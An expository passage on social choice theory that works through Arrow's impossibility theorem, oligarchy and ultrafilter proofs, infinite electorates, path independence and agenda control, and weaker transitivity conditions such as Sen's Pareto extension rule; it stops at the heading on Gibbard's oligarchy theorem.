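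A rule does not preserve transitivity if the members shared by two winning coalitions do not themselves form a winning coalition. Under majority rule with five voters, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} both win. Their only shared member is voter 3, who would have to win alone for the rule to preserve transitivity. In the profile from the proof, voter 3 has the ranking xyz, voters 1 and 2 have zxy, and voters 4 and 5 have yzx. Then x beats y and y beats z, each by three to two, but z beats x by four to one because only voter 3 ranks x above z.

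Transitivity would also require voter 1 to win alone, because the coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} share only that voter. But the coalitions {1} and {3} have no members in common, so the empty coalition would have to win as well, which violates groundedness.

The same test works for other rules:

| A comparison needs the acceptance of | Two winning coalitions | Shared members, who do not win | Result for x and z on the profile from the proof |
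|---|---|---|---|
| any one voter | {1} and {2} | nobody | z over x |
| any three voters | {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} | 3 | z over x |
| any four voters | {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} | 2, 3 and 4 | unranked |
| voters 1 and 2 and at least one other | {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} | 1 and 2 | unranked |

A quota of four out of five prevents three-way cycles but doesn't preserve transitivity. For example, four voters may rank x over y and four may rank y over z, while only three rank x over z and the other two rank z over x. The group then ranks x over y and y over z but leaves x and z unranked.

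In the last row, voters 1 and 2 each have a veto, but together they still need a third person to win. Vetoes alone are therefore not enough for transitivity. The people who hold them must also win whenever they agree, even against everyone else.

### Why equal treatment leaves only unanimity

If the rule is also anonymous, whether a coalition wins depends only on its size. Suppose the core group K left somebody out. We could then replace one of its members with that person. The new coalition would be the same size as K, so it would win, but it would not contain K, as every winning coalition must. K therefore includes everyone, and the only anonymous rule that meets the theorem's conditions is the intersection, under which the group accepts a comparison only if all its members do.

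Endriss and Grandi show that a quota rule can violate transitivity whenever the quota q is smaller than the number of people, even if the quota is 999,999 in an electorate of a million. Suppose q − 1 people accept x over y, y over z and x over z, one more person accepts only x over y, and another accepts only y over z. The first two comparisons then reach the quota, but x over z falls one vote short.

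Unequal voting power lets a rule avoid unanimity only if some people have no power at all. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use a condition much weaker than anonymity, called sensitivity, which requires only that each person's report make a difference to the result on at least one profile. People outside the core group never make a difference, so under sensitivity the core group must again include everyone. A committee could give its chair ten votes and each other member one, but if every member's vote sometimes matters and the collective relation is always transitive, the rule is still unanimity.

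Ranking a pair only when everyone agrees on it leaves the collective relation very incomplete. If five people's linear orders are independent and all orders are equally likely, the chance that they agree about a given pair is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, and the group would rank about three of them on average. A group with more similar orders would rank more pairs, but a single dissenter can still prevent it from ranking any, as when 99 people share one ranking and the hundredth has it in reverse.

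## What completeness adds: Arrow's dictator

An oligarchy with several members leaves a pair of alternatives unranked whenever two members rank the pair in opposite ways. A rule that preserves completeness as well as transitivity must rank every pair, so its oligarchy can have only one member, who is the dictator in Arrow's theorem.

### From a core group to one person

Suppose the members of a coalition C report "x over y" and everyone else reports "y over x", with no ties. A complete collective relation must include at least one of these comparisons. If it includes "x over y", C wins, because exactly the members of C report that comparison. If it includes "y over x", the complement of C wins for the same reason. C and its complement cannot both win, because their intersection, the empty coalition, would then also win. So for every coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both,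 and the filter of winning coalitions is an ultrafilter.

The core group K, which every winning coalition contains, can now have only one member. Let i be a member of K. The coalition of everyone except i does not contain K, so it loses, and therefore {i} wins. Then {i} must contain K, so K is {i}. The collective relation includes exactly the comparisons that i accepts.

Endriss and Grandi find the same person by repeated splitting. They divide a winning coalition with at least two members into two non-empty parts, A and B. Either A or its complement wins. If the complement wins, so does its overlap with the original coalition, which is B. So either A or B wins, and they can split the winning part again. In an electorate of 1,000, splitting as evenly as possible reaches a single person after at most ten steps.

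Both properties of the ultrafilter are necessary here. Under majority rule with five voters, exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins, but the overlap of two winning coalitions may lose. Under the intersection rule, the overlap of two winning coalitions always wins, but {1, 2} and its complement {3, 4, 5} both lose.

### A verdict on one pair is enough

The argument applied completeness only to x and y. Since the winning coalitions are the same for every pair, requiring the rule to rank one pair has the same effect as requiring it to rank them all. Suppose a committee compares 100 candidates and may leave any pair unranked except the two front runners. If its rule is unanimous, grounded and edge independent and preserves transitivity, one member still decides all 4,950 pairs. Endriss and Grandi build this into their general theorem, which requires only that the property to be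 preserved sometimes force at least one of two comparisons to be included.

If K had two or more members, the rule could not guarantee that even one pair would be compared. One member could report a linear order while the others reported its reverse. They would agree on nothing, and the collective relation would be empty. So a rule of this kind guarantees a comparison either on every pair or on none.

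### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem lists five conditions in their now-standard form: an unrestricted domain of weak orders, social ordering (the collective relation is always a weak order), weak Pareto, pairwise independence, and the absence of a dictator. A dictator is a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule for finitely many people and more than two alternatives satisfies all five conditions. With two alternatives, simple majority rule satisfies them, because a cycle needs at least three. With three or more, each condition is needed for the theorem, because if any one is dropped, some rule satisfies the other four.

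| Condition | Its work in the proof | A rule that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | supplies the profiles that test each coalition | majority rule for three voters, if some two of them always share a linear order |
| Social ordering | transitivity makes overlaps win, and completeness makes one side of every split win | simple majority rule |
| Weak Pareto | gives the first winning coalition, which is everyone | always returning the same linear order |
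| Pairwise independence | lets us describe the rule by coalitions for each pair | adding up points for each place in a ranking |
| No dictator | excludes the only possibility left | copying one person |

The word "dictator" refers to a pattern of agreement and need not imply power. The encyclopedia's entry describes a three-member committee that includes Zelig, a conformist who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Under majority rule, Zelig and this neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig meets the definition of a dictator despite only following others. An unrestricted domain excludes this case because it includes profiles in which the dictator disagrees with everybody else, and the dictator's strict preferences prevail there too.

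### What changes when people report ties

Endriss and Grandi derive Arrow's theorem from their own by treating his independence condition as edge independence, although the two conditions coincide only for linear orders. With ties, n people can compare x and y in 3ⁿ ways, but only 2ⁿ coalitions might accept "x over y". For two people, a pairwise independent rule may treat all nine combinations differently. Whether an edge-independent rule includes "x over y" can depend only on which of the four possible coalitions accepts it.

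The derivation therefore covers fewer rules than Arrow's theorem, but its conclusion is stronger. Under edge independence, the group copies the dictator's ties as well as the dictator's strict preferences, whereas under pairwise independence it may break those ties. In the earlier rule, for example, person 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but person 2 breaks person 1's ties. If person 1 ranks x and y equally, both above z, and person 2 reports zyx, the group's ranking is yxz.

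Unanimity for weak preferences can also fail. Suppose the group follows person 1 but breaks person 1's ties by a fixed order that puts the status quo first. If everyone is indifferent between a reform and the status quo, everyone considers the reform at least as good, yet the group ranks it strictly lower. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence and always returns a weak order, so a proof of Arrow's own version cannot assume unanimity for weak preferences.

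### The proof through strict preferences

The usual remedy is to work with strict preferences throughout. Bossert and Suzumura call a coalition decisive for x over y if the group strictly prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever anyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the coalition of everyone decisive for every pair.

A coalition that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. The proof follows the same steps as the earlier one for winning, with weak Pareto in place of unanimity. The profiles now do not specify how people outside the coalition compare the new pair, so by independence their comparisons of that pair cannot affect the result.

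Next, we divide a decisive coalition G with at least two members into non-empty parts A and B and show that one part is decisive.

1. Suppose B is not decisive for z over y. Then there is some way for people to compare y and z in which all of B strictly prefers z but the group does not.
2. By completeness, the group ranks y at least as high as z in that case.
3. Keep these comparisons of y and z. Let everyone in G strictly prefer x to y, and everyone in A strictly prefer x to z. Such rankings exist however the people outside A compare x and z.
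4. The group strictly prefers x to y, because G is decisive. Since it also ranks y at least as high as z, transitivity requires it to strictly prefer x to z.
5. Only the members of A had to prefer x to z, so A is decisive for that pair, and therefore for all pairs.

If B is decisive for z over y, it is also decisive for all pairs. We can therefore start with everyone and keep splitting the decisive group until it contains only one person, who is a dictator.

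The proof uses completeness only in step 2. It combines a strict preference with a weak one only in step 4, and every other step needs transitivity just for strict preference.

### When the dictator is indifferent

Arrow's theorem does little to determine how society ranks pairs that the dictator finds equally good. Arrow supposed that the dictator would let other members of society decide these. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, worked out which ways of doing so are consistent with Arrow's other conditions.

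A rule with a dictator can still produce an intransitive group ranking. Suppose the group follows person 1 whenever person 1 strictly prefers one alternative to another. When person 1 is indifferent about a pair, the group is indifferent if person 2 is too. Otherwise it ranks x over y, y over z or z over x, depending on the pair, whatever person 2's preference. This rule is pairwise independent and satisfies weak Pareto, and person 1 is its dictator. But if person 1 is indifferent among all three alternatives and person 2 ranks them without ties, the group's ranking is a cycle.

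The consistent rules resemble chains of command. In an example by Mossel and Tamuz, a company ranks w, x, y and z, and its chief executive decides every pair on which she has a strict preference. If she is indifferent between x and y, a subordinate decides, and x goes first if the subordinate is indifferent too. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. The example does not specify her other ties, but putting x and y above z and w in all those cases would complete the rule. The majority vote then cannot create a cycle, because it only orders two alternatives whose position relative to the others is already fixed. But she could not leave the pairs x and y, y and z, and x and z to three different people, because their decisions might form a cycle.

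### From Condorcet's cycle to every other rule

Most proofs of Arrow's theorem assume that the collective relation is always transitive and then find the dictator. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) instead starts with a rule that has no dictator and constructs a profile on which the rule produces a cycle. The proof assumes that individuals and the group have strict preferences.

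This assumption places no extra restriction on the group's ranking. Livson and Prokopenko prove that a rule satisfying Arrow's conditions apart from the ban on dictators cannot produce ties from linear orders. Suppose such a rule ties x and y when the members of C prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Let C report xyz and the others yzx. Everyone prefers y to z, so the group ranks y over z and hence x over z. Now let C report xzy and the others zyx. Everyone prefers z to y, so the group ranks z over y and hence z over x. But nobody has changed their comparison of x and z, so the rule violates independence.

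With three people and three alternatives, there are 216 profiles of linear orders and more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a linear order to each profile. D'Antoni first shows that any rule satisfying Arrow's conditions must treat all pairs alike and reverse its ranking of a pair when everyone reverses theirs. This leaves eight candidate rules. In the table below, the first and last rows each stand for three rules, one for each person.

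| Rule | Winning coalitions, apart from everyone | Rankings of persons 1, 2 and 3 that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy person 1 | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} | none |
| Follow the majority | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | xyz, yzx, zxy |
| Follow the minority unless all agree | {1}, {2}, {3} | xyz, yzx, zxy |
| Reverse person 1 unless all agree | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | zyx, yzx, zxy |

Checking every rule becomes impractical as the group grows, because there are 128 rules to check for four people and more than two billion for six. The general proof therefore takes a winning coalition C that contains no smaller winning coalition. Suppose C has at least two members, and divide it into non-empty parts A and B. Let everyone in A report xyz, everyone in B report zxy and everyone outside C report yzx.

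- Exactly the members of C accept "x over y", and C wins.
- Everyone except B accepts "y over z". B is smaller than C and lies inside it, so B loses and its complement wins.
- Everyone except A accepts "z over x", which wins for the same reason.

The result is Condorcet's cycle, with A, B and the people outside C in place of his voters. For majority voting among seven people, C can be any four of them. If one member of C reports xyz, the other three report zxy, and the three people outside C report yzx, then x beats y by 4 to 3, y beats z by 4 to 3, and z beats x by 6 to 1.

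If C consists of one person i, and the rule does not just copy i's ranking, then some winning coalition D leaves i out. Let i report zxy, D report yzx and everyone else report zyx. Then "x over y" wins because i accepts it, "y over z" because D does, and "z over x" because everyone does, which makes a cycle. D'Antoni tries this on a randomly generated rule for seven people, under which person 5 wins alone and persons 4 and 7 win together. With person 5 as i and persons 4 and 7 as D, the rule produces a cycle.

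Livson and Prokopenko use the same groups to build their cycle through all the alternatives. With four alternatives, suppose A reports wxyz, B reports zwyx and the people outside C report xyzw. The members of C put w over x, everyone except B puts x over y and y over z, and everyone except A puts z over w. All three coalitions win, so the collective preference runs in a cycle from w to x to y to z and back to w, and no alternative ranks first.

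### Without the Pareto condition

In 1972, Robert Wilson examined whether better rules become possible without weak Pareto, the condition that seems to give individuals power over the result. Mossel and Tamuz state his first theorem for rules under which no alternative ranks strictly above another on every profile. If such a rule is pairwise independent and always returns a weak order of three or more alternatives, it declares all alternatives equal on every profile, has a dictator, or has an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

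*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009) gives an exact list of the rules for linear orders. For n people there are 2n rules, each of which either copies or reverses one person's ranking.

Wilson's second theorem keeps only pairwise independence, the unrestricted domain and the requirement that the group ranking be a weak order. Every such rule contains a fixed weak order of the alternatives that no profile can reverse. In this order, x is at least as high as y if the group ranks it so on at least one profile. The order is complete because on any profile the group ranks x at least as high as y or y at least as high as x. It is also transitive. If one profile yields xRy and another yields yRz, we can combine everyone's comparison of x and y from the first with their comparison of y and z from the second. By independence, xRy and yRz both hold on the combined profile, so xRz holds there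 too because the group ranking is transitive.

People's preferences can therefore affect only the order of alternatives that are tied in the fixed order. When three or more alternatives are tied, the rule either ranks them all equal or has a dictator or an inverse dictator over them. If only two are tied, any method of ranking them is allowed.

For example, a rule could always place w and x above y and z, and use majority votes to order w against x and y against z. This rule is pairwise independent, has no dictator and always returns a weak order. But it violates weak Pareto, because it ranks w above y even if everyone prefers y. So without weak Pareto, a rule can use majority voting only if it fixes most of the ranking in advance.

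### Infinite electorates

Repeated splitting reaches a single person only if the electorate is finite. In 1970, Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many people, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. Julian Blau had apparently known this by 1960 but never published a proof, according to Eastaugh's *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023).

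Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The earlier rule, which accepts a comparison when all but finitely many people do, is transitive but incomplete. If the odd-numbered people prefer x to y and the even-numbered people prefer y to x, neither side wins. A complete rule must choose a winning side in this split and every other, and the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. The winning coalitions then form an ultrafilter, which is called free if it contains no one-person coalition. Every coalition in a free ultrafilter is infinite, because repeatedly splitting a finite winning coalition would eventually leave one person who wins alone.

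The rule that accepts a comparison whenever the people who accept it form a winning coalition then gives a weak order on every profile, without a dictator. But the rule cannot treat everyone alike. Suppose all odd-numbered people hold one relation and all even-numbered people hold another. If persons 1 and 2 swap relations, persons 3 and 4 do the same, and so on, the two groups exchange relations and the collective ranking changes.

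Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, argued that something like a dictator remains. Eastaugh explains that under Arrow's other conditions, the decisive coalitions always form an ultrafilter, and a dictator exists exactly when that ultrafilter contains a one-person coalition. Bengt Hansson proved the converse in 1976, showing that every ultrafilter comes from some rule that satisfies these conditions.

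The ultrafilter property means that if we divide the electorate into finitely many groups, exactly one of them is decisive. Suppose there is a continuum of voters, each with a negligible share of the population. If we divide them into 100 equal groups, then divide the decisive group into 100 equal groups, the new decisive group contains one ten-thousandth of the population. Further divisions make it as small as we like. An "invisible dictator" is the ideal point to which these shrinking groups converge. Noguchi (2010), in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, describes how Kirman and Sondermann add such points to the set of people, one for each free ultrafilter, so that actual individuals can approximate them.

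Bossert and Suzumura reply that describing the rules this way does not make them dictatorial, because no actual person always prevails. Still, power is highly concentrated on any given profile. Grouping people by how they rank three alternatives produces at most thirteen groups, exactly one of which is decisive. Under the rule based on a free ultrafilter, that group's ranking, ties included, becomes the collective ranking. A different profile may divide people differently and make a different group decisive.

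These rules are plentiful but hard to specify. Noguchi reports Hansson's result that, with an infinite electorate and finitely many alternatives, the set of non-dictatorial rules is as large as the set of all rules satisfying Arrow's other conditions. Yet the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are not enough to prove that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. Eastaugh notes that, given those axioms, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to this statement.

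Restricting which coalitions count makes it possible to give a concrete example of a non-dictatorial rule, though not a computable one. Eastaugh describes a result by H. Reiju Mihara for a society with one person for each natural number, in which a coalition counts only if a computer program can decide who belongs to it. Any non-dictatorial rule for this society that satisfied Arrow's other conditions would contain enough information to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can do this. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara nevertheless gives an example of such a rule and shows how to calculate how it ranks a pair of alternatives using an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can.

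## Whether a group needs a transitive and complete ranking

Arrow's theorem matters only if a group needs a transitive and complete ranking. Arrow originally required one because he thought collective choice should be rational in the way an individual's choice is. Critics asked why a group should be rational in that sense, and defenders of the requirement then turned to the practical problems that cycles cause.

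### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to groups. He and Gordon Tullock restate the objection in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their later book, available on Econlib. They argue that a person chooses what serves their goals, while a group decision is only the result of putting members' separate choices through an agreed rule. Unless the group is a kind of organism with its own aims, they see no reason to expect or want its decisions to form an orderly pattern.

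Group rationality can also mean how well a group's decisions serve goals that an observer sets for it. This definition may work if the members share those goals, but it helps little when people want different things from politics.

Buchanan and Tullock require transitivity of individuals but not of groups. They assume that each person can rank the possible results of collective action consistently, and they think any theory of human organisation needs some such assumption. In the three-voter cycle, each member has a transitive ranking. The committee does not, but on their view it does not need one. In his 1954 article, Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles, since a majority cannot impose its will permanently if another majority can overturn it.

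This answers the analogy between groups and persons, but a committee still has to choose an alternative. A voter with the ranking xyz can choose x, but when majorities form a cycle, the committee has no best alternative, because whichever one the committee picks, a majority prefers another.

### Who sets the order of votes

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a new reason for transitivity: it makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Suppose three committee members rank three alternatives xyz, yzx and zxy. They vote on two alternatives, drop the loser, and then vote between the winner and the third. There are three possible agendas.

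| First vote | Alternative that enters last | Winner if members always vote for the one they prefer | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | z | z | y |
| y against z | x | x | z |
| z against x | y | y | x |

If members vote for the alternative they prefer in each pair, the last alternative to enter always wins, so a chair who wants x only has to schedule y against z first.

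The winner changes if members look ahead. Under the first agenda, they can see that x would lose to z in the second vote, while y would beat z. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between z and y, and y wins because the first two members prefer it. The first member votes against x, their favourite, because x would then lose to z, the alternative they like least. A chair who expects members to vote this way can still secure any of the three results by choosing the agenda.

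With four alternatives, a committee can even choose an option that every member likes less than another. Suppose the rankings are wxyz, zwxy and yzwx, and members always vote for the alternative they prefer.

1. w meets z, and z wins by two to one.
2. z meets y, and y wins by two to one.
3. y meets x, and x wins by two to one.

The committee has chosen x, although all three members prefer w to x. It never put those two to a vote.

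If members vote for what they prefer, an alternative that beats every other one wins no matter when it enters the voting. When such an alternative exists, a group that only wants a winner from one fixed list does not need a full ranking. A cycle among the other alternatives would matter only if the winner became unavailable.

### How much transitivity path independence requires

Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, turned Arrow's undeveloped remark about paths into a formal condition. A group can divide the alternatives into smaller sets, choose from each, and then choose again from what it has chosen. Its choices are path independent if the final result does not depend on how it divided the alternatives.

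Let C(S) be the alternatives that the group chooses from a set S. There may be several, if the group considers them equally acceptable. Path independence requires that, for any two sets S₁ and S₂,

C(S₁ ∪ S₂) = C(C(S₁) ∪ C(S₂)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that quasi-transitivity, which is weaker than full transitivity, is enough for a complete collective relation to meet this condition. Suppose the group chooses from each set the alternatives that nothing in the set beats. Anything unbeaten in the whole set survives both stages. We need to show that nothing else does.

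Suppose x survives both stages, but some y in the whole set beats it. Then y dropped out in the first stage, or it would have eliminated x in the second. So something in y's part beats y, perhaps something else beats that, and so on. Strict preference has no cycles, so this chain ends at an alternative w that nothing in its part beats. Strict preference is also transitive, so w beats x. But w reaches the second stage and eliminates x there, which contradicts the assumption that x survives.

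The three kinds of intransitive relation from the earlier table of complete relations show where path independence fails:

| Collective relation | Choice from all three at once | x and y first, then z | y and z first, then x | x and z first, then y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over z, x level with y, y level with z | x and y | x and y | x and y | x and y |
| x over y, y over z, x level with z | x | x and z | x | x |
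| x over y, y over z, z over x | nothing | z | x | y |

The relation in the first row is quasi-transitive, and every path leads to the same result. The second relation is acyclic, so the group can always choose something, but z survives on one of the paths because y is eliminated before being compared with z.

Arrow's 1963 reply therefore supports transitive strict preference, but gives no general reason to require transitive indifference. Plott's procedure keeps every tied alternative until the end, but a committee that breaks ties as it goes may also need transitive indifference. With the relation in the first row, it could drop x after a tie with y, then drop y after a tie with z, and finish with z even though it strictly prefers x to z. Full transitivity prevents this because the survivor is then always at least as good as everything the committee has dropped. The committee could also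 prevent it by waiting until the end to break ties.

Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. But Gibbard proved that every rule it allows gives each member of some group a veto, which makes these rules unattractive.

### What completeness is for

Completeness guarantees a verdict on every pair of alternatives. Arrow defended it by arguing that one of the alternatives will come about whatever the group does. If the group reaches no verdict, the existing arrangement usually continues. Suppose a council cannot compare a proposed budget with last year's, and last year's continues by default. Supporters of last year's budget then get what they want without having to win a vote.

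A complete relation can still be unhelpful. The union rule ranks every pair, but it treats every disagreement as a tie, so the group needs another way to choose among the tied alternatives. Completeness is most useful together with acyclicity. If strict preference has no cycles, every finite set contains an alternative that no other alternative in the set beats. If the relation is also complete, that alternative is at least as good as all the others. If the relation is incomplete, the alternative may be unbeaten only because the group has not compared it with its rivals.

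Whether a group can accept a missing verdict depends on what it wants the ranking for. A panel that compares living standards across countries can publish the comparisons it is sure of and leave out the rest. A committee that has to act can ignore a missing verdict between two candidates if it ranks a third above both. It can also accept one if it has time to look for a better option, or if its members agree on what should happen when they fail to decide. Drafters who require a large majority for constitutional amendments do so deliberately, so that the existing text stands when opinion is divided. The council's missing verdict on the budget is harder to defend if nobody ever agreed that last year's budget should stand by default.

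### Independence and fixity

Both the analogy with persons and the argument from paths assume that the group has one relation and consults it whenever it chooses. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, questions that assumption. The paper, which Gibbard wrote in 1969, traces Arrow's impossibility mainly to a combination of two requirements:

- Independence: the group's choice does not depend on individual preferences that involve unavailable alternatives.
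- Fixity: a single collective relation determines the choice from every available set, and this relation does not depend on which alternatives are available.

Gibbard argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines any rationale for fixity. Arrow imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the poll, and held that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But if only preferences about available alternatives matter, then adding z to x and y makes people's comparisons of z with x and y relevant. It is then unclear why the group's choice from all three should agree with the choice it would have made between x and y on less information.

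A points system based only on the available alternatives satisfies independence but violates fixity. Suppose three people have the ranking xyz and two have yzx. Each person gives an alternative one point for every available alternative they rank below it. With all three available, y gets 7 points, x gets 6 and z gets 2, so y wins. With only x and y available, x wins 3 to 2. No single relation can produce both choices, because the first requires y to be at least as good as x, and the second requires x to be strictly better.

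This example also shows why someone might want fixity. The two people who favour y can make y win by nominating z, whom nobody ranks first. Controlling the list of candidates here gives the same kind of power as controlling the agenda did in the cycle.

Arrow's story about the dead candidate can also be read another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the story one candidate becomes unavailable but nobody's ranking changes. Pairwise independence compares two profiles in which people have different rankings. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mixed up two conditions. If the point of the story is that a loser's death should not unseat the winner, it supports consistency between choices from different sets, which is close to what Gibbard rejects. Gibbard's argument is stronger if the point is that opinions about unavailable candidates are irrelevant.

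### Consistent choices without a collective relation

Suppose we drop the collective relation and ask only that the rule choose at least one alternative from every finite set. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reprints a 1976 paper with Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes and Jerry Kelly that investigates whether this avoids the impossibility. It considers several ways in which choices from different sets might be consistent:

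- The Chernoff condition: if the group chooses x from a set, it also chooses x from any smaller set that contains x.
- The superset property: the group never responds to a larger set by choosing only some of the alternatives it chose from the smaller one.
- The generalized Condorcet property: if the group chooses x, alone or in a tie, from every pair that x forms with another member of a set, it also chooses x from the whole set.
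- Property β: if the group chooses both x and y from a set, and still chooses x from a larger set, it also chooses y from the larger set.

Different combinations of these conditions correspond to different degrees of transitivity:

| The group's choices satisfy | This is equivalent to |
|---|---|
| Chernoff and β | choosing the best alternatives under a complete, transitive relation |
| Chernoff, superset and generalized Condorcet | the same with a complete, quasi-transitive relation |
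| Chernoff and generalized Condorcet | the same with a complete, acyclic relation |
| Chernoff and superset | path independence |

Path-independent choices need not come from any relation. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives xyz and another ranks them zyx, and the group chooses every alternative that somebody ranks first among those available. From each pair, it chooses both alternatives, so a relation that produced these choices would have to tie all three. The group would then choose all three when they were available together, but it chooses only x and z, because nobody ranks y first. The choices are still path independent, since the order in which the group considers the alternatives doesn't affect the result.

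This freedom is of little use, because path independence still makes strict preferences between pairs transitive. Suppose the group chooses x over y and y over z. If it compares y and z first, it keeps y and then chooses x over y, so its choice from all three must be x alone. If it compares x and y first, it keeps x and then chooses between x and z. The result must be the same, so the group chooses x over z.

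That is enough to bring vetoes back. Each row of the following table lists conditions that no rule can satisfy together with the Pareto condition and pairwise independence, if there are at least three alternatives and people may have any weak orders. A person has a veto if the group's choice between x and y includes x whenever that person strictly prefers x to y. Positive responsiveness means that if x wins or ties against y, and then only one person changes their comparison, in favour of x, x wins alone.

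| Consistency condition | Other conditions | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Path independence | nobody has a veto | at least three |
| Path independence | no dictator, positive responsiveness | at least three |
| Chernoff | nobody has a veto, positive responsiveness | at least four |

The second result follows quickly from the proof of the first, which shows that a rule without a dictator gives at least two people vetoes. When these two people disagree about x and y, the group must choose both, and a third person cannot break the tie by changing their mind. This violates positive responsiveness. The rule that chooses everybody's favourites has this defect because it gives everyone a veto. On Condorcet's three-voter profile, it chooses all three alternatives.

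The Chernoff condition is weaker than path independence, but it still rules out majority cycles. If the group chooses an alternative from x, y and z, it must also choose that alternative, alone or in a tie, from each pair containing it. So at least one of the three loses to neither of the others, which is impossible in a cycle because each alternative loses to another.

Blair and colleagues concluded that "binary rationality per se is not the culprit". Giving up the collective relation does not help if choices from large sets must still constrain choices from pairs. This limits Gibbard's diagnosis. Anyone who rejects fixity because the relevant information changes with the available set has the same reason to reject the Chernoff condition, which requires that an option chosen when z was available still be chosen after z is removed.

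Conditions that constrain only the choice from the larger set are easier to satisfy. For example, a group could choose the smallest set of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside the set by majority vote. On pairs, this is simple majority rule, so with at least three people nobody has a veto, and one person's change of mind can break a tie. The rule satisfies the generalized Condorcet property and property β. It violates the Chernoff condition, because it chooses x, y and z from a three-way cycle but only x from x and y. It can also be too permissive. For the committee with the rankings wxyz, zwxy and yzwx, it chooses all four alternatives, although every member prefers w to x.

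### Whether cycles discredit democracy

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from these results, arguing that voting cannot reveal a will of the people. Reasonable rules can produce different results from the same rankings, as when the five people above choose x by majority vote and y by points. When majorities cycle, the result may also depend on the agenda or on strategic voting. Since observers usually see only the result, they cannot tell how much of it reflects what voters wanted. Riker thought democracy could still serve a more modest purpose by letting voters remove officials they disliked.

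Buchanan's objection weakens part of this argument. If a group can't have a consistent preference, a cycle is no evidence that democracy has failed to find one. But Riker's concern about manipulation doesn't depend on a group having preferences. A chair who sets the agenda when there is a cycle has more power than the other members.

Gerry Mackie, another political scientist, replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined Riker's historical cases, including the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico, and Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860. Mackie argued that the evidence did not support Riker's claim that these cases involved cycles. He also rejected pairwise independence as a requirement of rational collective choice, and held that reasonable voting rules usually agree because real voters' rankings are far from random.

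Arrow's theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles, which supports Mackie's position on mass elections. Many of Riker's cases came from legislatures, where a few members can control the order of votes. According to Riker, they could also introduce a new proposal to create a cycle.

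## Weaker forms of transitivity and who gains a veto

A committee can choose without a transitive ranking. Acyclicity guarantees an unbeaten alternative in every finite list, and quasi-transitivity guarantees path independence. In 1982, the economists Douglas Blair and Robert Pollak called transitivity "probably the least defensible" of the conditions that imply a dictator in Arrow's theorem, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) report in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. Weakening transitivity removes the dictator, but most of the rules that then become available let individuals block decisions, and the others need large majorities.

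### The Pareto extension rule

Sen showed that quasi-transitivity is compatible with Arrow's other conditions with the Pareto extension rule, which ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone strictly prefers y to x. A strict collective preference therefore needs unanimity, and all other pairs tie. When individual relations are complete, this is the same as the union rule, because someone ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone strictly prefers y to x.

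The rule gives a complete relation on every profile, since people cannot all strictly prefer x to y and also all strictly prefer y to x. It satisfies weak Pareto by definition, and pairwise independence because it compares x and y using only people's comparisons of those two. With at least two people there is no dictator, because a single dissenter is enough to make x and y tie. Collective strict preference is also transitive, because if everyone strictly prefers x to y and y to z, everyone strictly prefers x to z.

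*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) uses a slightly more decisive version, in which x beats y if everyone finds x at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers x. The two versions differ only when someone is indifferent.

Consider again the committee with the rankings wxyz, zwxy and yzwx:

| Pair | Votes | Majority rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|
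| w and x | 3 to 0 for w | w over x | w over x |
| w and y | 2 to 1 for w | w over y | tie |
| w and z | 2 to 1 for z | z over w | tie |
| x and y | 2 to 1 for x | x over y | tie |
| x and z | 2 to 1 for z | z over x | tie |
| y and z | 2 to 1 for y | y over z | tie |

Majority rule settles every pair but creates a cycle. The Pareto extension rule avoids the cycle by declaring five of the six pairs tied. Its result is not transitive, because x ties with y and y ties with w, yet w beats x. The committee can at least rule out x, which majority rule could have selected under an unlucky agenda. It still has no basis for choosing among w, y and z.

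### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

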